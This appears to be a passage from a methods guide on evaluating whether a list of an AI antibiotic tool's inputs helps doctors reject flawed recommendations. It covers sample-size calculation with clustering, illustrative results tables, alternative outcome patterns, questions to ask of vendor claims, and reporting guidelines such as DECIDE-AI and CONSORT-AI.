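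The evaluators can base other hidden flaws on information that the tool never received. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2026) names several things that records capture poorly, including the progress of a surgical wound, plans for dealing with the source of an infection, and bedside assessments. A tool without this information can recommend the wrong drug even when every item on its list looks reasonable.

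The 24 cases come from a pool of 120, with 60 of the first type and 20 of each of the others. The evaluators assign cases so that four doctors in every group judge each one. This lets them test many cases while keeping each session short. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of AI advice, used only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish, and lists this as a limitation. Physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study took a median of 106 seconds per case, so 24 cases would take about 42 minutes at that pace.

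Rotation also works on a large scale. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study outside medicine, had 1,277 people each judge about 12 texts from a pool of 678.

### How many doctors the study needs

The sample size has to allow for repeated judgments by the same doctor. The within-clinician correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from differences between doctors. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for trials that randomise whole groups of people, such as all the patients of one clinic. It also works when each "group" is a set of judgments by one doctor:

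judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rejection rates, and n is the number of relevant cases per doctor. The last bracket, called the *design effect*, is the factor by which clustering increases the required sample size.

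Suppose a pilot study suggests that doctors reject 35% of the revealed flaws without the list, and the evaluators want to detect a rise to 60%. Without clustering, they would need 59 judgments per group. With four cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, which raises the number to 77, or 20 doctors per group.

The number of doctors needed depends heavily on these assumptions. Sivaraman and colleagues planned their sample for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, the antibiotic study would need 33 doctors per group. It would need 55 per group to detect a rise of only 15 points at a correlation of 0.1.

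### The results

The table shows how many recommendations each group rejected.

| Recommendation | Output only | Real list | Sham list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound basis | 24 of 240 (10%) | 24 of 240 (10%) | 26 of 240 (11%) |
| Right, unsound basis | 8 of 80 (10%) | 34 of 80 (43%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |
| Wrong, flaw revealed | 28 of 80 (35%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |
| Wrong, flaw hidden | 29 of 80 (36%) | 30 of 80 (38%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |

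The main comparison is between the real list and the output alone when the list reveals the flaw. The difference is 65% − 35% = 30 percentage points. If all the judgments were independent, its standard error would be:

√[(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 80] = 7.5 points

Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the design effect, √1.3, gives 8.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 13 to 47 points. An analysis that ignored the clustering would give 15 to 45. With a correlation of 0.4, the interval would be 8 to 52.

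The other rows help explain the 30 points. Doctors with the list rejected no more of the sound recommendations, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They also rejected hardly any more of the recommendations with hidden flaws, as expected if they were responding to what the list showed. The gain on revealed flaws was 29 points larger than the gain on hidden ones (interval about 9 to 49, if a doctor's judgments are equally correlated across the two types). The sham list had almost no effect, and the rejection rate for revealed flaws was 27.5 points higher with the real list than with the sham (interval about 11 to 44). Of the 52 reasons doctors gave for rejecting a recommendation with a revealed flaw, 43 mentioned the flaw.

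The cases where the AI recommended the right drug on an unsound basis also support the claim. Doctors rejected 43% of these recommendations with the list and 10% without it. But an ordinary accuracy score counts these rejections as mistakes, because a judgment is correct only if the doctor follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. By that score, doctors were correct in 345 of 480 judgments (71.9%) without the list and 344 (71.7%) with it. Researchers who reported only accuracy would have concluded that the list was useless.

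The extra rejections need not harm patients, because a doctor can reject the tool's reasoning and then prescribe the same drug for a better reason. The evaluators can check the prescriptions to see how often this happened.

The results support the registered claim, but not a claim that doctors will catch the tool's errors. Even with the real list, doctors followed 78 of 160 wrong recommendations (49%), made up of 28 of the 80 with a revealed flaw and 50 of the 80 with a hidden one. The hospital would still need another safeguard against hidden flaws, such as regular checks of the tool against local resistance data.

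### Why four fixed cases would not be enough

The interval of 13 to 47 points allows for differences between doctors but not between cases. Suppose the evaluators had shown everyone the same four revealed flaws. If the date of the old culture was unusually prominent in two of them, the 30-point difference might be due more to those two cases than to the list.

Suppose, as in the earlier example with radiologists, that the benefit has a standard deviation of 20 points across cases.

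| Revealed-flaw cases in the study | Standard error from cases | Combined standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20/√4 = 10 points | √(8.6² + 10²) = 13.2 points | 4 to 56 points |
| 20 | 20/√20 = 4.5 points | √(8.6² + 4.5²) = 9.7 points | 11 to 49 points |

With only four cases, adding more doctors would not reduce the 10 points. The interval of 4 to 56 is also too narrow, because four cases give only a poor estimate of how much cases vary.

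Psychologists have the same problem with stimuli, the words and pictures they show in experiments. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring variation between stimuli can substantially bias results. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), researchers can generalise beyond their stimuli without drawing them at random from all possible stimuli, as long as they could equally well have chosen others. The evaluators of the antibiotic tool could therefore build their own cases, but their conclusions would apply only to similar flaws.

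The analysis also has to let the benefit of the list vary between cases. The model in *Calibrating LLM Explanations* lets only the difficulty of the texts vary, so its intervals may be too narrow, even with 678 texts. Sivaraman and colleagues' analysis also allowed for differences between cases, but their study had only six cases.

### Three other patterns of results

The same study could have produced very different results. The table shows the percentage of recommendations rejected in three alternative outcomes, with the original output-only group for comparison.

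| Recommendation | Output only | More trusting (real list) | More suspicious (real list) | More careful (real list) | More careful (sham list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound basis | 10% | 4% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Right, unsound basis | 10% | 4% | 25% | 10% | 11% |
| Wrong, flaw revealed | 35% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Wrong, flaw hidden | 36% | 20% | 59% | 51% | 49% |

**Higher accuracy without better discrimination.** In the "more trusting" pattern, the list makes doctors follow nearly every recommendation. In a hospital where 95% of recommendations were right, these rejection rates would raise accuracy from 87% to 92%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the improvement. But doctors would miss 80% of the errors instead of 64%. Their ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones (d′) is about 0.9 with or without the list, so the list has only made them less willing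 to reject recommendations.

Something similar happened to the 50 general practitioners in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*. Correct AI advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13 to 17 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 24. The doctors also became more confident after incorrect advice. If the same changes occurred with a tool that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about 11 to 14 points, and the average would not show the harm from the tool's errors.

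**In the "more suspicious" pattern, doctors reject more of everything.** They reject 60% of the revealed flaws, almost as many as in the original result, which would look impressive if reported alone. But they also reject a quarter of the sound recommendations, and they reject hidden flaws nearly as often as revealed ones, although the list shows nothing wrong with the hidden ones. The gap in rejection rates between wrong and right recommendations widens from 26 to 34 points, but d′ is still about 0.9. The doctors' threshold for rejection has moved, and a warning label might have had the same effect as the list.

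**Equal effects of the sham and the real list.** In the "more careful" pattern, doctors catch more errors without rejecting more right recommendations, and here they do so equally with either list. Patients benefit, but perhaps only because any list of inputs prompts doctors to look through the record again. In that case, a simple reminder to check the record might work as well, and the hospital could not claim that doctors were reviewing the tool's reasons. The evaluators should also check how many inputs the sham lists shared with the real ones, because a large overlap could explain the equal effects.

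With 20 doctors per group, the interval around the difference between the two lists would extend about 18 points either way, which is too wide to show that they work equally well. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 63 doctors per group. *Quality Without Usefulness* defined a negligible difference as roughly 5 points either way at a baseline of 40%, and counted two conditions as equivalent only if at least 95% of the estimated probability fell within that range. In one comparison of accuracy with and without an explanation, only about 35% fell within it, so the lack of a significant difference did not show that the two conditions were equivalent. The judges in those experiments were language models standing in for lay readers, so the results are weak evidence about doctors, but the rule is worth copying.

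### Questions for a published study or a vendor's claim

A hospital can ask the same questions of a journal article and a sales presentation:

- Does the claim concern accuracy, how often clinicians follow the tool, or their ability to recognise an unsound basis?
- Did a comparison group see the same outputs without the explanation?
- How many outputs were wrong, and could a reader have discovered why from the explanation?
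- What share of right outputs did clinicians reject, and what share of wrong ones?
- Did the researchers check that the explanation described what drove the output?
- Did they include a sham explanation, or another control for its appearance?
- How many different cases did they use, and does the analysis allow for differences between cases as well as between clinicians?
- Were the clinicians, the time available and the error rate similar to those in this hospital?

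Few studies will have a good answer to every question. The comparison group and the separate rejection rates matter most, because without them a reader cannot tell the original result from the "more trusting" and "more suspicious" patterns.

Vendors often cite high usefulness ratings instead. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with whether it influenced their prescriptions. Adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation also made no substantial difference to the doses they chose.

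If a study's results look good, the next step is to look for a replication with different cases. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new, comparable stimuli as well as new participants, so that the result does not depend on quirks of the original set. A vendor could do this for the antibiotic tool by using records from another hospital, where different bacteria and prescribing habits might produce different errors.

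### What reporting guidelines require

A reader can answer these questions only if the researchers report enough detail. Reporting guidelines list what an article should include, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* found 27 for health AI from 2020 to 2025 alone. The most relevant to human use is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It treats the clinicians who use a system as participants in the study, alongside the patients. Researchers should report:

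- how they recruited the users, how many they planned to include, and what experience and training the users had;
- how the system presented its outputs, when clinicians used it, and who made the final decision;
- how often clinicians used the system and whether they used it as intended;
- how often clinicians agreed with it, why they departed from its recommendations, and whether it changed their minds;
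- errors by the system or its users, with their causes and consequences for patients;
- usability, and how performance changed as users gained experience.

DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in which the decisions affect real patients, so it does not cover the antibiotic study, which uses simulated decisions. The evaluators could still use most of its checklist. CONSORT-AI, the guideline for randomised trials of AI, is closer to their design. It asks researchers to describe the expertise that users need, how outputs contributed to decisions, and any analysis of performance errors. If they did no such analysis, they should explain why.

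Many studies omit this information. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 trial reports against CONSORT-AI. Only 33.8% fully reported human–AI interaction, and 36.5% fully reported performance errors. The scoring was strict, since a report had to satisfy every question the reviewers had derived from an item to count as fully reporting it.

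Adherence to DECIDE-AI also looks poor. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, found that 19 studies reported an average of 30.3% of the AI-specific items, compared with 84.7% of the generic ones. Some of these studies predate the guideline, so the figure partly reflects older reporting habits. In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, two of six studies assessed agreement between clinicians and the system, and none reported whether errors occurred.

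Vasey and colleagues describe the DECIDE-AI checklist as a minimum for reporting and say that following it does not indicate methodological quality. They left out interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a system's output, because there was no generally accepted way to measure it. Researchers can therefore report every item without testing whether clinicians understood the basis of a recommendation.
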